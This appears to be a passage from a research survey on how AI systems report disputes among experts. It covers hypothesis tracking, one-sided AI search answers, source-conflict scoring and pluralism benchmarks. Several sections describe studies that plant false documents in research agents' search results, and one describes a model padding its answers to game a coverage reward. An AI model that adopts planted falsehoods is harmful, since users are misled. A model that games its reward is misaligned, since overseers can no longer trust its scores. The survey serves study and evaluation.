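| Gloria | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 2.37 |

Gloria is the correct answer, and the motive accounts for 82% of the gap. The invented motive looked weak when judged by itself, and the program kept an early suspicion of Chris from affecting the total. Unlike ACH, this scoring also counts supporting evidence.

In a mystery with one culprit, a model would get no credit for carefully explaining why either suspect might be guilty, so neither system's success shows that it can leave a question unresolved. Researchers could test that by deleting Gloria's motive from the story and checking whether the system still names a murderer. Investigators also know in advance to ask about means, motive and opportunity, whereas experts may disagree about which questions matter.

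Making a model follow fixed steps can even reduce the number of hypotheses it finds. Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026), in *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*, gave GPT-4 ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot. When they just asked for hypotheses, it found 10 of the 15 in the answer key, six of them in full. When they had it follow a fixed series of steps, it found more of the relevant facts but only three hypotheses. This was a preliminary study of one old model, but the trade-off matters for reporting because an account of a disagreement needs both the positions and the evidence behind them.

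### Twelve techniques and fifteen models

In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of how well models generate hypotheses when no single answer is correct. They collected 988 documents, including scientific papers, accident reports and accounts of computer failures, and used AI to remove the conclusions and keep the facts. They then asked 15 models for hypotheses worth investigating.

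In one condition, each model answered directly. In the other, it could choose from 12 structured analytic techniques, including ACH, brainstorming and building a chronology, and pass the results of each on to the next. Another AI model compared the answers in pairs on criteria such as grounding in the facts and, where models could submit several hypotheses, how varied those hypotheses were. The researchers turned the results into chess-style ratings. In a check on 1,500 comparisons, the AI judge ranked the models much as human experts did, although agreement was weaker in biomedicine.

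The techniques raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by nearly 60, on a scale where the best and worst models were about 360 points apart. Nine models gained and six lost, and the average change was almost exactly zero. A model's initial strength was a poor predictor of whether it would gain.

The ratings for individual fields are more informative. In financial analysis, computer failures and accident investigation, where models could submit any number of hypotheses, the techniques raised ratings by about 25 points on average and 11 of the 15 models improved. In biomedicine, machine learning and social science, where models had to submit one main hypothesis, ratings fell by about 25 points and 12 models got worse. The fields differ in other ways too, but we would expect this pattern if the techniques mainly help models find alternatives, because extra alternatives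 are less useful when a model has to choose one.

Zhong and colleagues also noticed that some models identified several plausible explanations in their working, then needlessly submitted only a few. They call this "candidate compression" and saw it particularly when models used the techniques. They found it by reading a selection of traces and didn't measure how often it happened. Still, it shows that a model can lose positions without converging prematurely, by considering every side of a dispute and then leaving some out of its answer.

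The models chose and combined the techniques themselves, so the ratings can't show what ACH contributed. Its poor record with human analysts is a reason not to assume it caused the gains. The judge also wasn't asked whether a set of hypotheses represented what experts believe, or how much support each one had.

### Keeping the hypotheses outside the model

Another approach is to have the language model propose hypotheses while a separate program stores and weighs them. Piriyakulkij and colleagues do this with sequential Monte Carlo, a method that approximates Bayes' rule with a limited number of hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a description in words and a version in code. When evidence arrives, the language model suggests revised hypotheses. The program runs their code and gives more weight to those that predicted the evidence and to those with shorter descriptions. It then draws a new set,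 in which heavily weighted hypotheses may appear several times and lightly weighted ones may disappear.

The researchers wanted to reproduce human learning, including its mistakes. In one test, people and programs had to work out the rule behind each of 250 number-processing tasks from a series of examples. The new method proposed only five hypotheses at each step, yet it matched human accuracy better than an earlier program that searched up to 500,000. Language models alone did not solve the tasks well or behave like people. These results show that tracking hypotheses can be efficient, but a method that imitates people well may also settle on an answer too early, as people do.

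It did so in another test, where people saw numbers from an unknown category. Those who saw 30, 31 and 33 first tended to guess "numbers around 30", and kept that guess even after 24, 21, 36 and 39 suggested multiples of three. When 31 came late in the series, people favoured multiples of three and ignored the exception. The order wouldn't affect exact Bayesian updating, because multiplying the same likelihoods in any order gives the same result. It affected the program because the program can keep only some of the hypotheses.

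Anchoring became stronger when the researchers cut the number of tracked hypotheses from 70 to 20, which imitated the effect of distracting people with another task. With fewer draws, the program is more likely to lose an improbable hypothesis. In a simplified calculation where a hypothesis has a 2% probability and the program draws its new set independently, the chance of losing it is 0.98⁷⁰, or 24%, with 70 draws and 0.98²⁰, or 67%, with 20. If later evidence strongly supports a lost hypothesis, the language model has to generate it again.

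*LAMB* (2026) proposes a related design for AI agents that work on long tasks. The design stores the facts common to all the hypotheses separately from the details of each, then gives more weight to hypotheses that correctly predicted what happened. The same separation would suit a report on experts who agree on the facts but explain them differently.

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chooses what evidence to collect. A small language model generates many candidate explanations, and a larger one organises them into a main hypothesis and alternatives. While confidence is low, the program picks the experiment on which the hypotheses' predictions differ most, refits the hypotheses to all the data, and repeats. It found the correct equation in 67.6% of tasks on an existing test of physical laws and 35.1% on a new set about enzymes, and it recovered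 the whole network in 31.1% of tasks about how genes regulate one another. It outperformed earlier methods on all three sets of tasks and needed between a fifth and a half as many experiments as the strongest of them.

These were simulated systems with one hidden answer, and the program could run an experiment whenever it needed one. Someone reporting a dispute about AI and jobs can't do that. It would also be hard for a program to calculate how likely the Danish result is under each explanation, so it would have to use a language model to estimate this, as Piriyakulkij and colleagues did in a shopping task where the hypotheses couldn't be written as code. The weights would then depend on the judgment of the same model they were supposed to constrain. A reporter could still use the method for choosing experiments to decide what evidence to look for, because evidence on points where rival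 explanations make different predictions might settle the dispute.

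## How AI reports treat sources that contradict each other

An AI system that answers from the web can fail to report a disagreement between sources fully, for several reasons. Its search may return only one side's pages. It may find both sides but trust whichever it reads first. Or it may read about the whole dispute but leave most of it out of the answer.

### From search results to text

Different AI products can start from very different evidence. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Smith and colleagues sent 11,500 queries in December 2025 to ordinary Google search, to the AI Overviews that appear above its results, and to Gemini 2.5 Flash with search switched on. On average, only 18% of the pages listed for a query by either the AI Overview or the ordinary results appeared in both. With about nine pages in each list, they shared roughly three. On debate questions,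 such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights, AI Overviews and Gemini had fewer than two pages in common.

Two different lists of sources can contain the same arguments, so low overlap doesn't prove that a position was left out. But the AI products were also less likely to use government and educational sites, and AI Overviews changed more than ordinary search results when the researchers ran the same query twice.

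Repeated searching doesn't remove this risk, because a deep research agent's early results influence what it searches for next. *VeriTrace* (2026) describes an agent that scores the quality of its sources and records where they disagree, but its developers warn that even these steps can't fully prevent bias from early search results.

An agent that finds both sides of a disagreement may still fail to weigh them. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, had GPT-5 examine the complete record of two research agents' work on 100 tasks each, looking for cases where an agent overlooked conflicts between sources or relied too heavily on the first or most prominent sources it found. One agent did this in 10 reports and the other in 23. Some tasks probably turned up no conflicting sources, so the rate among tasks that did may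 be higher. Of these 33 reports, 27 also contained claims that the agent's evidence didn't support.

AI systems also lose disagreement at the last stage, when they write the answer. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, points out that an answer can be plausible without representing the perspectives in its sources. It cites earlier research in which summaries of online posts underrepresented some perspectives, as did the reference summaries that researchers treat as the standard. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), an audit of five AI search systems, found that biases in the choice of sources grew as the systems wrote their answers.

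Products from the same company can differ greatly in how often they take a stance. Grossman and colleagues found that 33.4% of Google's AI Overviews took a stance on sensitive queries, including political ones, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. Both products use similar models, so the sources and instructions Google gives them probably explain more of the difference than the models do.

### How often research agents give one side

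In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how one-sided the answers from public AI search products are. They asked the products 168 debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out the arguments on contentious issues. The questions lean towards one answer, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

GPT-5 split each answer into statements and labelled each as for, against or neutral towards the view implied in the question. The researchers counted an answer as one-sided unless it had at least one statement for and one against. They also had a model rate each answer's confidence from 1 to 5, and called an answer overconfident if it was one-sided and scored 5. The table shows the results for the deep research products in August 2025. Its last column also covers 135 questions that specialists contributed.

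| System | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers | Relevant statements with no support in the listed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% |
| YouChat | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% |

An answer passes this test if it includes a single opposing sentence. GPT-5's reports averaged about 142 statements, yet more than half of its answers to debate questions included nothing in support of one side. Longer research helped somewhat, since GPT-5's ordinary web search gave one-sided answers 69.7% of the time and Perplexity's did so for over 83% of the questions.

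Copilot's results show that a cautious tone is a poor sign of balance. Almost all its answers were one-sided, but none sounded fully confident. The hedging might lead a reader to assume that the answer had considered the other side.

AI reports can be one-sided partly because of how the question is worded. When researchers asked GPT-5 Deep Research about the same debate with opposite slants, it agreed each time with whichever view the question implied and gave a one-sided answer. An agent asked why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels may never search for reasons why it can.

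The measure has two weaknesses as a test of faithful reporting. It doesn't account for how much support each side has, so an answer that correctly rejects a fringe view counts as one-sided. And an answer that gives one side fifty sentences and the other a single dismissive sentence counts as balanced.

The models behind these products have changed since the audit, and nobody seems to have repeated it on newer systems. More recent figures measure different things. *AgentDisCo* (2026) reports balance scores of about 84 out of 100 for the research agents of Claude and Doubao, a Chinese assistant. These scores rate the quality of balance and can't be converted into a share of one-sided answers, so they don't show whether agents have improved.

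### Counting conflicts claim by claim

Many fact-checking measures count a claim as supported if any source backs it, even if another source contradicts it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from September 2025. Someone asked Perplexity, "Should we all get vaccinated?" and it replied that vaccination was strongly recommended for everyone. Some of the pages it retrieved supported this, but others described exceptions, such as people with severe allergies.

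ConflictScore checks each claim against each source separately. A language model first breaks the answer into individual claims. It then labels every source as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A source that supports only part of a claim counts as supporting it, so "most people should get vaccinated, but some with severe allergies shouldn't" can agree with all the pages. Two scores follow, and lower is better for both:

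> count score = claims with at least one supporting and one contradicting source ÷ all claims

> ratio score = the average, over all claims, of contradicting sources ÷ (supporting + contradicting sources)

In the researchers' main example, an answer makes six claims. Each has at least one supporting source, so an older measure would give the answer full marks. Four of the claims also have a contradicting source, which makes the count score 4/6, or 0.67. The ratio score is 0.38. The source counts below are illustrative, but they produce both of these scores:

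| Claim | Supporting sources | Contradicting sources | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | **0.38** |

Claims 5 and 6 add nothing to the ratio score, so the four contested claims must average a little over one half. This means that when its sources disagreed, the answer tended to agree with the minority of them.

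The two scores can differ sharply. If every source contradicts a claim, the claim is free of conflict by the count score because no source supports it, but its ratio is 1, the worst possible. Anyone using only the count score would miss that the answer is wrong.

### What the test collections contain

To check that the labelling works, Liu and colleagues built ConflictBench, a set of 2,293 claims with accompanying documents. They adapted it from earlier collections, which contain quite different kinds of conflict:

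| Collection | Source of the conflict | Conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|
| ConflictingQA | Real web pages disagree on a contentious question, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design | 355 |
| AmbigDocs | Pages describe different people, places or things with the same name | 291 |
| ContraQA | Passages altered to contradict the originals | 424 |
| MacNoise | A program or language model put false answers into real passages | 210 |

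The method correctly identified whether sources conflicted in 93% of cases when Gemini 3.5 Flash did the labelling. The researchers examined 50 of the errors and attributed 28 to faulty labels in the original collections, so the method's true accuracy may be slightly higher.

About half of the conflicts in ConflictBench are planted falsehoods, and only 28% are differences of opinion. A faithful report would correct the falsehoods and present the differences of opinion, but ConflictBench gives the same credit for detecting either. A high score therefore shows that a system can detect contradictions, but not that it can handle each kind appropriately.

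Other collections have similar limits. WikiContradict consists of contradictions between Wikipedia passages, and ConflictBank also covers conflicts between documents and what a model learned in training. Neither kind of conflict is in itself a dispute among experts.

### Asking for balance

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be balanced. Liu and colleagues tried this with 100 contentious topics from ConflictingQA. They gave three models the conflicting pages and asked for a three-paragraph report. The basic instruction didn't mention disagreement. The balanced one told the model to hedge and to consider all perspectives. The strict one added detailed rules, such as attributing information to its source and avoiding definite claims unless the sources agreed. These are the average count scores:

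| Model | Basic | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

The instructions barely helped. The models' own sources still contested about half the claims in the reports, and Qwen3 did worse under the strict rules than with no guidance.

But the score itself may be part of the reason. Suppose a report on young workers and AI reads: "Brynjolfsson and colleagues' results suggest that AI is displacing beginners. Humlum and Vestergaard's results suggest that it isn't." This is a fair description of the two studies. ConflictScore would split it into two claims, and the labelling model could easily label each study as supporting one claim and contradicting the other. Both claims would count as contested, giving the report a count score of 1 and a ratio score of 0.5.

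Now suppose the report reads, "AI may be displacing beginners, but the evidence is mixed." This single claim could count as partly supported by both studies and score a perfect 0 on both measures. But the reader learns less, because the sentence leaves out which study found what.

Liu and colleagues suggest that this explains why the strict instructions sometimes backfired, since they explicitly ask for attribution. If so, the strict reports may have been more faithful than their scores imply. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the scores didn't improve than that the reports didn't become more faithful.

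Balancing instructions can also overcorrect. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) includes an instruction to weigh the strongest evidence on each side "even-handedly", with a warning that the model's documents may over-represent one position. The model is meant to give a balanced answer only if the question is "genuinely contested", which it has to decide for itself. If it mistakes a settled question for an open one, following the instruction can lead to false balance.

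### Showing the model its conflicts

Another approach is to find the conflicts in a draft and send them back to the model. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model wrote that the internet protocol IPv6 is not fundamentally more secure than its predecessor, IPv4. One source supported this and five contradicted it. When given this conflict, the model wrote instead that people often describe IPv6 as having security advantages, and added the risk raised by the one source that had supported its original claim.

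The researchers tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that checks whether models repeat common misconceptions. Four models chose between two answers after reading ten search results, then reconsidered if ConflictScore found a conflict. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points for all four. Simply telling the models to watch for contradictions produced smaller gains.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained the most. On the questions where ConflictScore found a conflict, Gemini had originally given 50 wrong answers and 171 right ones. When it reconsidered, it corrected 37 of the wrong answers but changed five of the right ones to wrong ones. Some of this gain may come from the second attempt, which the models in the comparison didn't get.

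TruthfulQA has one correct answer per question, so these results show only that feedback helps a model choose between conflicting sources, not that it helps the model describe a dispute. In one mistake, a model asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal. After ConflictScore flagged the conflict, the model changed its answer because several pages said that chewing gum was illegal, despite instructions not to simply follow the majority.

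### When one source is false

Some of the pages on the chewing gum question are just wrong, so the contradiction between them isn't a dispute among experts. An AI system that treated every contradiction as a debate would give false claims credibility they don't deserve. Two studies from July 2026 suggest that research agents often do something worse and believe the false source.

In *DRNoise* (2026), researchers wrote 100 tasks whose answers an agent has to piece together from records. One task asks which supplier had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Certificates and delivery records identify Brindle Components, and so does a second set of records, but no single document names it as the answer. The researchers then added one false document, a short trade article that names Orison Fabrication. Accuracy collapsed:

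| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

The models usually had access to evidence against the false answer. GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one truthful record in all 100 of its runs with a false document. But the ready-made answer in that document led it to stop searching too early (premature convergence). It searched 4.5 times on average, compared with 7.1 without one, and the number of runs in which it found a complete set of records fell from 45 to 16.

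GPT-5.4 answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly when it was given all the records along with the false document. When it had to search for the evidence, it answered only 12 correctly, and a general reminder to verify its sources raised this to 28. Telling it to check summaries against the underlying records raised the number to between 64 and 67, but that instruction more or less reveals where the false information is.

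These tasks have short factual answers. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested whether the same thing happens in long reports, using 100 research tasks, two open-source agents and three language models. For each task, they wrote a false conclusion and generated documents that argued for it. No report endorsed the false conclusion without these documents, but 54.7% did when one of them was in the search results.

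Adding more false documents had little effect, and the average share of reports that adopted their conclusion never exceeded 61.0%, even with five. The documents' position in the search results also hardly mattered, but timing mattered much more. With three false documents, 40.5% of reports adopted the conclusion when the agent found them at the start, and 85.5% did when it found them just before writing. Reports also adopted the conclusion more often from documents that looked like research papers (61.0%) than from social media posts (37.5%).

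The agents' models could recognise the documents as false. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five search-enabled models, including the three that ran the agents, all judged to be false. A model that rejects a document when asked to check it may still rely on it during a long task. For one of the agents, adding an instruction to verify evidence and a second agent to check the finished report reduced adoption from 60–76% to 15–62%, depending on the model.

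The researchers gave the agents false documents, so these figures don't show how often reports go wrong in ordinary use. But they may understate the problem, because Zhu and colleagues counted a report as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion. A report that presented the conclusion as one side of a legitimate debate would apparently have passed.

### Telling an error from a dispute

ConflictScore gives every source equal weight, so it can't distinguish credible dissent from error. If nine reliable sources support a claim and one false page contradicts it, the count score marks the claim as contested, just as it would if the sources were split five to five. The ratio score separates these two cases, at 0.1 and 0.5, but it would still be 0.1 if the one contradicting source were a respected dissenter instead of a false page. Training a model to lower its count score might teach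 it to hedge on established facts whenever it found a bad page.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and propose weighting sources by reliability. In a first attempt, they had a model assess how trustworthy its sources were before reconsidering its answers, but accuracy rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

Another option is to have the model work out why the sources differ before it writes. When Cattan and colleagues told models to do this, the responses improved substantially, though many still didn't suit the type of conflict. Mishra and colleagues trained four small models to judge each document, name the type of conflict, and then answer or decline to answer.

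This training made the models much better at recognising when the documents couldn't support an answer. Their scores rose from at most 0.43 to at least 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and needless refusals. Their handling of conflicts improved less. The share of responses that suited the type of conflict rose from between 66% and 81% to between 77% and 82%, and even telling the trained models the correct type added only about one percentage point. The AI judges that scored their handling of conflicts agreed only moderately with human reviewers, and agreed least on misinformation and complementary answers.

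Progress on misinformation is also hard to measure because the collections contain so few real cases. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses Cattan and colleagues' questions to test ways of identifying the type of conflict. Only four of its test questions involve misinformation, so a system could get all four wrong with little effect on its overall accuracy. The researchers had to plant false documents to get more cases.

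## Measuring whether positions are covered and fairly weighted

ConflictScore compares an answer only with the sources the AI system retrieved, so it can't detect when the search missed a position. Researchers can find such gaps only with an independent list of the positions people hold. They also need to know how many people hold each position to judge whether an answer weights it fairly.

### Three kinds of pluralism

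In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define three ways for a model to represent many views. Under Overton pluralism, a single answer presents every reasonable position. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Under steerable pluralism, the model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user requests. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a given population would.

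Suppose 70% of economists held the patient view of AI and jobs. An Overton-pluralistic model would describe the alarmed, patient and excited views together. A steerable model would argue for the patient view with anyone who asked for it. A distributional model would give the patient view in about 70% of conversations and one of the other two in the rest.

A report of expert disagreement mainly needs Overton pluralism, because each reader usually sees only one answer. A distributional model could match the distribution of expert views perfectly across thousands of conversations and still give each reader a single verdict. But each answer also needs to state how much expert support each position has. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly defined Overton window can produce false balance. They suggest presenting the support or certainty for each position, though they note that models have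 difficulty doing this.

Steerability, or how well a model can be prompted to argue for a given position, matters less, but testing it can reveal positions a model handles badly. In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) had 27 models write essays on political propositions while playing people with extreme views. Most of the models wouldn't or couldn't argue for authoritarian positions, and the share of the political map that a model's essays covered ranged from under 1% to 67%. The study tested political views rather than expert ones, and a model that refuses to argue for a view might still summarise it well.

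Ordinary training already moves models towards Overton pluralism. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) used 434 questions from ConflictingQA to compare Llama 2 before and after its training as a chat assistant. The original model mostly answered yes or no, and its answer often changed when the question was repeated. The chat version gave both sides far more often and was more consistent. Giving both sides isn't always an improvement, because at least one of the questions, whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, is not a matter of expert disagreement.

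### Coverage, validity and weight

Wu and Bodhwani give two formulas for checking an answer against a list of real positions:

> coverage = real positions in the answer ÷ all real positions

> validity = real positions in the answer ÷ all positions in the answer

Suppose experts hold four positions, and an answer lists five, three of them real. Its coverage is 3/4 because it misses one position, and its validity is 3/5 because it attributes two positions to experts who don't hold them. Both figures are needed because a model can raise its coverage by listing every view it can think of, or get a perfect validity score by listing only one real position.

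Both figures depend on where one position ends and the next begins. If a researcher decides that the missing position is two positions, coverage falls to 3/5 even though the answer hasn't changed. Mentioning a topic is also easier than covering a position. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared AI-written book reviews with human ones and found that models covered the topics people raised much better than the perspectives they took.

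Neither formula considers how many experts hold each position. Suppose the experts split 70/20/7/3 and the answer gives all four positions equal space. One way to measure the mismatch is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of shares:

> ½ × (|0.70 − 0.25| + |0.20 − 0.25| + |0.07 − 0.25| + |0.03 − 0.25|) = 0.45

The distance is 0 when the shares match and 1 when they don't overlap. Here, 45% of the answer would have to move from one position to another to match the experts. Total variation is a standard measure, but applying it to the space in an answer is an illustration, not a published metric. Space is a rough measure of weight, because an unfamiliar position may take longer to explain. An answer that states the percentages can also give every position a paragraph without misleading readers.

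Comparing the shares that an answer states or implies with those in a poll of experts may be better. In the Clark Center's poll on AI and unemployment, about 66% of the panel were uncertain, 25% disagreed and 9% agreed. The reply "Economists are evenly divided" implies that half agree and half disagree, which is a distance of 0.66 from the poll. The reply "No" implies that everyone disagrees, which is a distance of 0.75. The two scores are similar, so someone still has to read the answer to find out what is wrong with it.

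An answer can also score well on weight while omitting a position. For the four-position question, an answer that implied shares of 70, 20, 10 and 0 would have a distance of just 0.03, even though it left out a real position. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend checking separately for missing minority answers. They also point out that matching how often people give an answer doesn't show that a model has understood their reasons.

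### What OvertonBench measured

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents OvertonBench, the largest test of coverage with human judges. The viewpoints came from 1,208 people in the United States, chosen to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Fifteen of the 60 questions were political, and the rest concerned values and everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age.

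For each of three questions, each participant wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other people. An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if that group's average rating was at least 4, meaning "mostly represented". A model's score was the share of viewpoints it covered, averaged over the questions.

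Scores adjusted for question difficulty ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3 to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. Even when the researchers counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it, the score was only 0.69. When they weighted each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it, the average rose from 0.39 to 0.48. But a model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that.

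The two versions can give very different scores, as they did for o4-mini on the gun control question. The algorithm found six viewpoints, and o4-mini covered two of them, stricter laws to reduce violence (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%). It therefore scored 0.33 without weights and 0.66 with them. The other seven models covered none of the viewpoints.

OvertonBench probably measures whether people feel represented rather than whether an answer mentions their position, since seven models are unlikely to have discussed gun control without mentioning any common position. Someone who wants stricter laws might give a 3 to an answer that explains their view and the opposing view equally fairly. If so, a faithful account of an expert dispute could score badly because people on every side would be a little dissatisfied with it.

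Some viewpoints also represent very few people. Only about 60 people answered each question, and the algorithm found as many as 19 viewpoints on one question. On universal basic income, o4-mini covered one viewpoint out of six, and that viewpoint represented 1.7% of participants, or roughly one person. The unweighted score gives the same penalty for missing that person's viewpoint as for missing the majority's.

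The score does not penalise invented positions, so it measures coverage but not whether the reported positions are real. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which adapts the measure to simulated lawmakers, warns that longer texts could inflate the score. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also deliberately left out questions that require specialised knowledge, so their finding that models often fail to represent the public's views on contested values is weak evidence about how well models report disputes among experts.

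### Coverage and neutrality

OvertonBench found that models whose answers covered more views tended to look more politically slanted. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with results from Model Slant, an earlier study in which people judged which of two answers leaned further towards one US party. On the questions both studies used, coverage and perceived neutrality had a moderate negative correlation (r = −0.41).

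The researchers suggest that a model can look neutral by giving one bland, centrist answer that leaves out minority views, while an answer that includes several distinct views may strike readers as biased. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The correlation also comes from only seven models, so chance alone would often produce one at least this large. The comparison does show that a model can rank high on both coverage and slant, since o4-mini had the highest coverage on these questions and ranked as the second most slanted in Model Slant.

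Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict them from a participant's written view and their ratings of other models' answers. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.70 for an average of the person's other ratings. The predicted scores ranked the models much as people had, except that Gemini's prediction would have moved Claude 3.7 Sonnet from second-to-last place on the political questions almost to the top. When the researchers used this method on newer models, Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro came last with 0.19, but an error as large as the one for Claude would change that order.

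### Training a model to cover more

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) used coverage as a training reward. They started with descriptions of situations, each with a list of relevant perspectives. The model wrote several answers for each situation, and a program scored each answer. Training then made the model more likely to produce the answers that scored above the group's average.

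An answer could score up to 1.5 points for the share of listed perspectives it covered, up to 0.3 for giving perspectives that differed from one another, and up to 0.2 for following a set format. A smaller program judged whether two perspectives matched, and each listed perspective could match only one in the answer, so a single vague sentence couldn't earn credit for several.

Without the part for distinct perspectives, the model kept padding its answers to gain coverage points, and they grew longer and longer. When that part was included, answer length levelled off and coverage was slightly higher.

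The table compares small models that were told to give many perspectives with the same models after training made that instruction unnecessary. The first test uses the researchers' own data and scores from 0 to 100 how strongly an answer implies the listed perspectives. The second is an adjusted version of OvertonBench that uses an AI judge.

| Model | Own test, instructed | Own test, trained | OvertonBench, instructed | OvertonBench, trained |
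|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.9 | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | not trained | 0.441 | not trained |

The trained models beat the far larger GPT-5.4 on their own test, but on OvertonBench they gained only 0.03 to 0.09 and GPT-5.4 stayed ahead. Part of the improvement was therefore probably specific to the kind of list the models had trained on.

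That list is the main weakness. A language model wrote the original perspectives, and people only reviewed them. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that these perspectives may lean towards the values of majority groups. They also had a language model add perspectives until every situation had at least five. A model trained this way gets no examples of questions with only one defensible answer, so it could learn to produce false balance.

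The reward doesn't measure validity either. In the four-position example, an answer that gave the three real positions would earn the same coverage points as one that also gave two invented positions. The model would lose no points for the invented positions as long as they were distinct.

### Where the list of positions should come from

Public opinion is a suitable guide for questions about values, but a poor one for technical disputes. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. By the second criterion, a popular misconception about vaccines would count as a reasonable answer to include. A report can mention that many people believe it, but shouldn't list it among the experts' positions.

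Surveys show which positions experts hold and how common each one is. They can also correct experts' mistaken impressions of what their colleagues believe. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) asked natural language processing researchers for their own views and their guesses about their colleagues' views. It concentrated on controversies where social media or a few dominant voices might have distorted those guesses. An AI system that learned about a field from its most visible members could pick up the same distortions.

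Experts haven't been surveyed on most disputes, and a survey offers only the positions its designers thought of. Small minorities are also hard to measure. If three experts in a sample of 100 choose a position, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to more than 8%, even if the sample is random.

The research literature covers far more disputes than surveys do, and it includes the evidence and arguments that a survey's tick boxes leave out. But it is hard to work out from thousands of papers what the positions are and how much support each has.

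### Nine explanations of superconductivity

Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, tried this with a decades-long dispute over why some materials carry electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. The standard theory of superconductivity attributes the lack of resistance to interactions between electrons and vibrations in the material, but it can't explain these high-temperature cases. Physicists have proposed many alternatives and haven't agreed on one.

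The researchers found about 180,000 papers on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year. A program grouped the abstracts by topic, and physicists refined the groups into nine competing mechanisms. GPT-5 mini then scored each paper's support for each mechanism from 0 to 5, guided by about 25 expert-labelled examples. The researchers included some examples that supported no mechanism to teach the model that it could give a paper zero for all nine.

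Of the roughly 18,000 papers, 5,446 supported at least one mechanism, and those papers supported an average of 1.8 each. Three mechanisms dominated: antiferromagnetic (a type of magnetic) fluctuations, the vibrations described by the standard theory, and strong interactions among electrons. But support differed greatly between families of materials, and most of the papers were about one family, the copper-based cuprates. A single total for the whole field would therefore partly reflect which materials physicists chose to study.

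The researchers checked the method on 50 random papers by varying the instructions, the wording of the abstracts, the randomness of the output and the model. The ranking of the mechanisms stayed much the same, and switching models made the most difference. The results also fitted known physics. For example, papers supporting antiferromagnetic fluctuations often relied on neutron scattering, the usual way to observe them. These checks are encouraging, but they don't show that the scores are accurate. All the models came from OpenAI, and the scores would be stable even if the models all misread abstracts in the same way.

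Cheng and colleagues then gave more weight to papers with many citations and to recently invented methods. With their settings, a method introduced 20 years ago counts for about 37% as much as a new one. This weighting raised support for some newer explanations of the cuprates and lowered support for the standard theory of pure elements such as lead. The researchers describe the shift away from the standard theory as bringing out emerging reinterpretations. It may instead have made a settled question look more open, since the standard theory is the textbook explanation for those elements.

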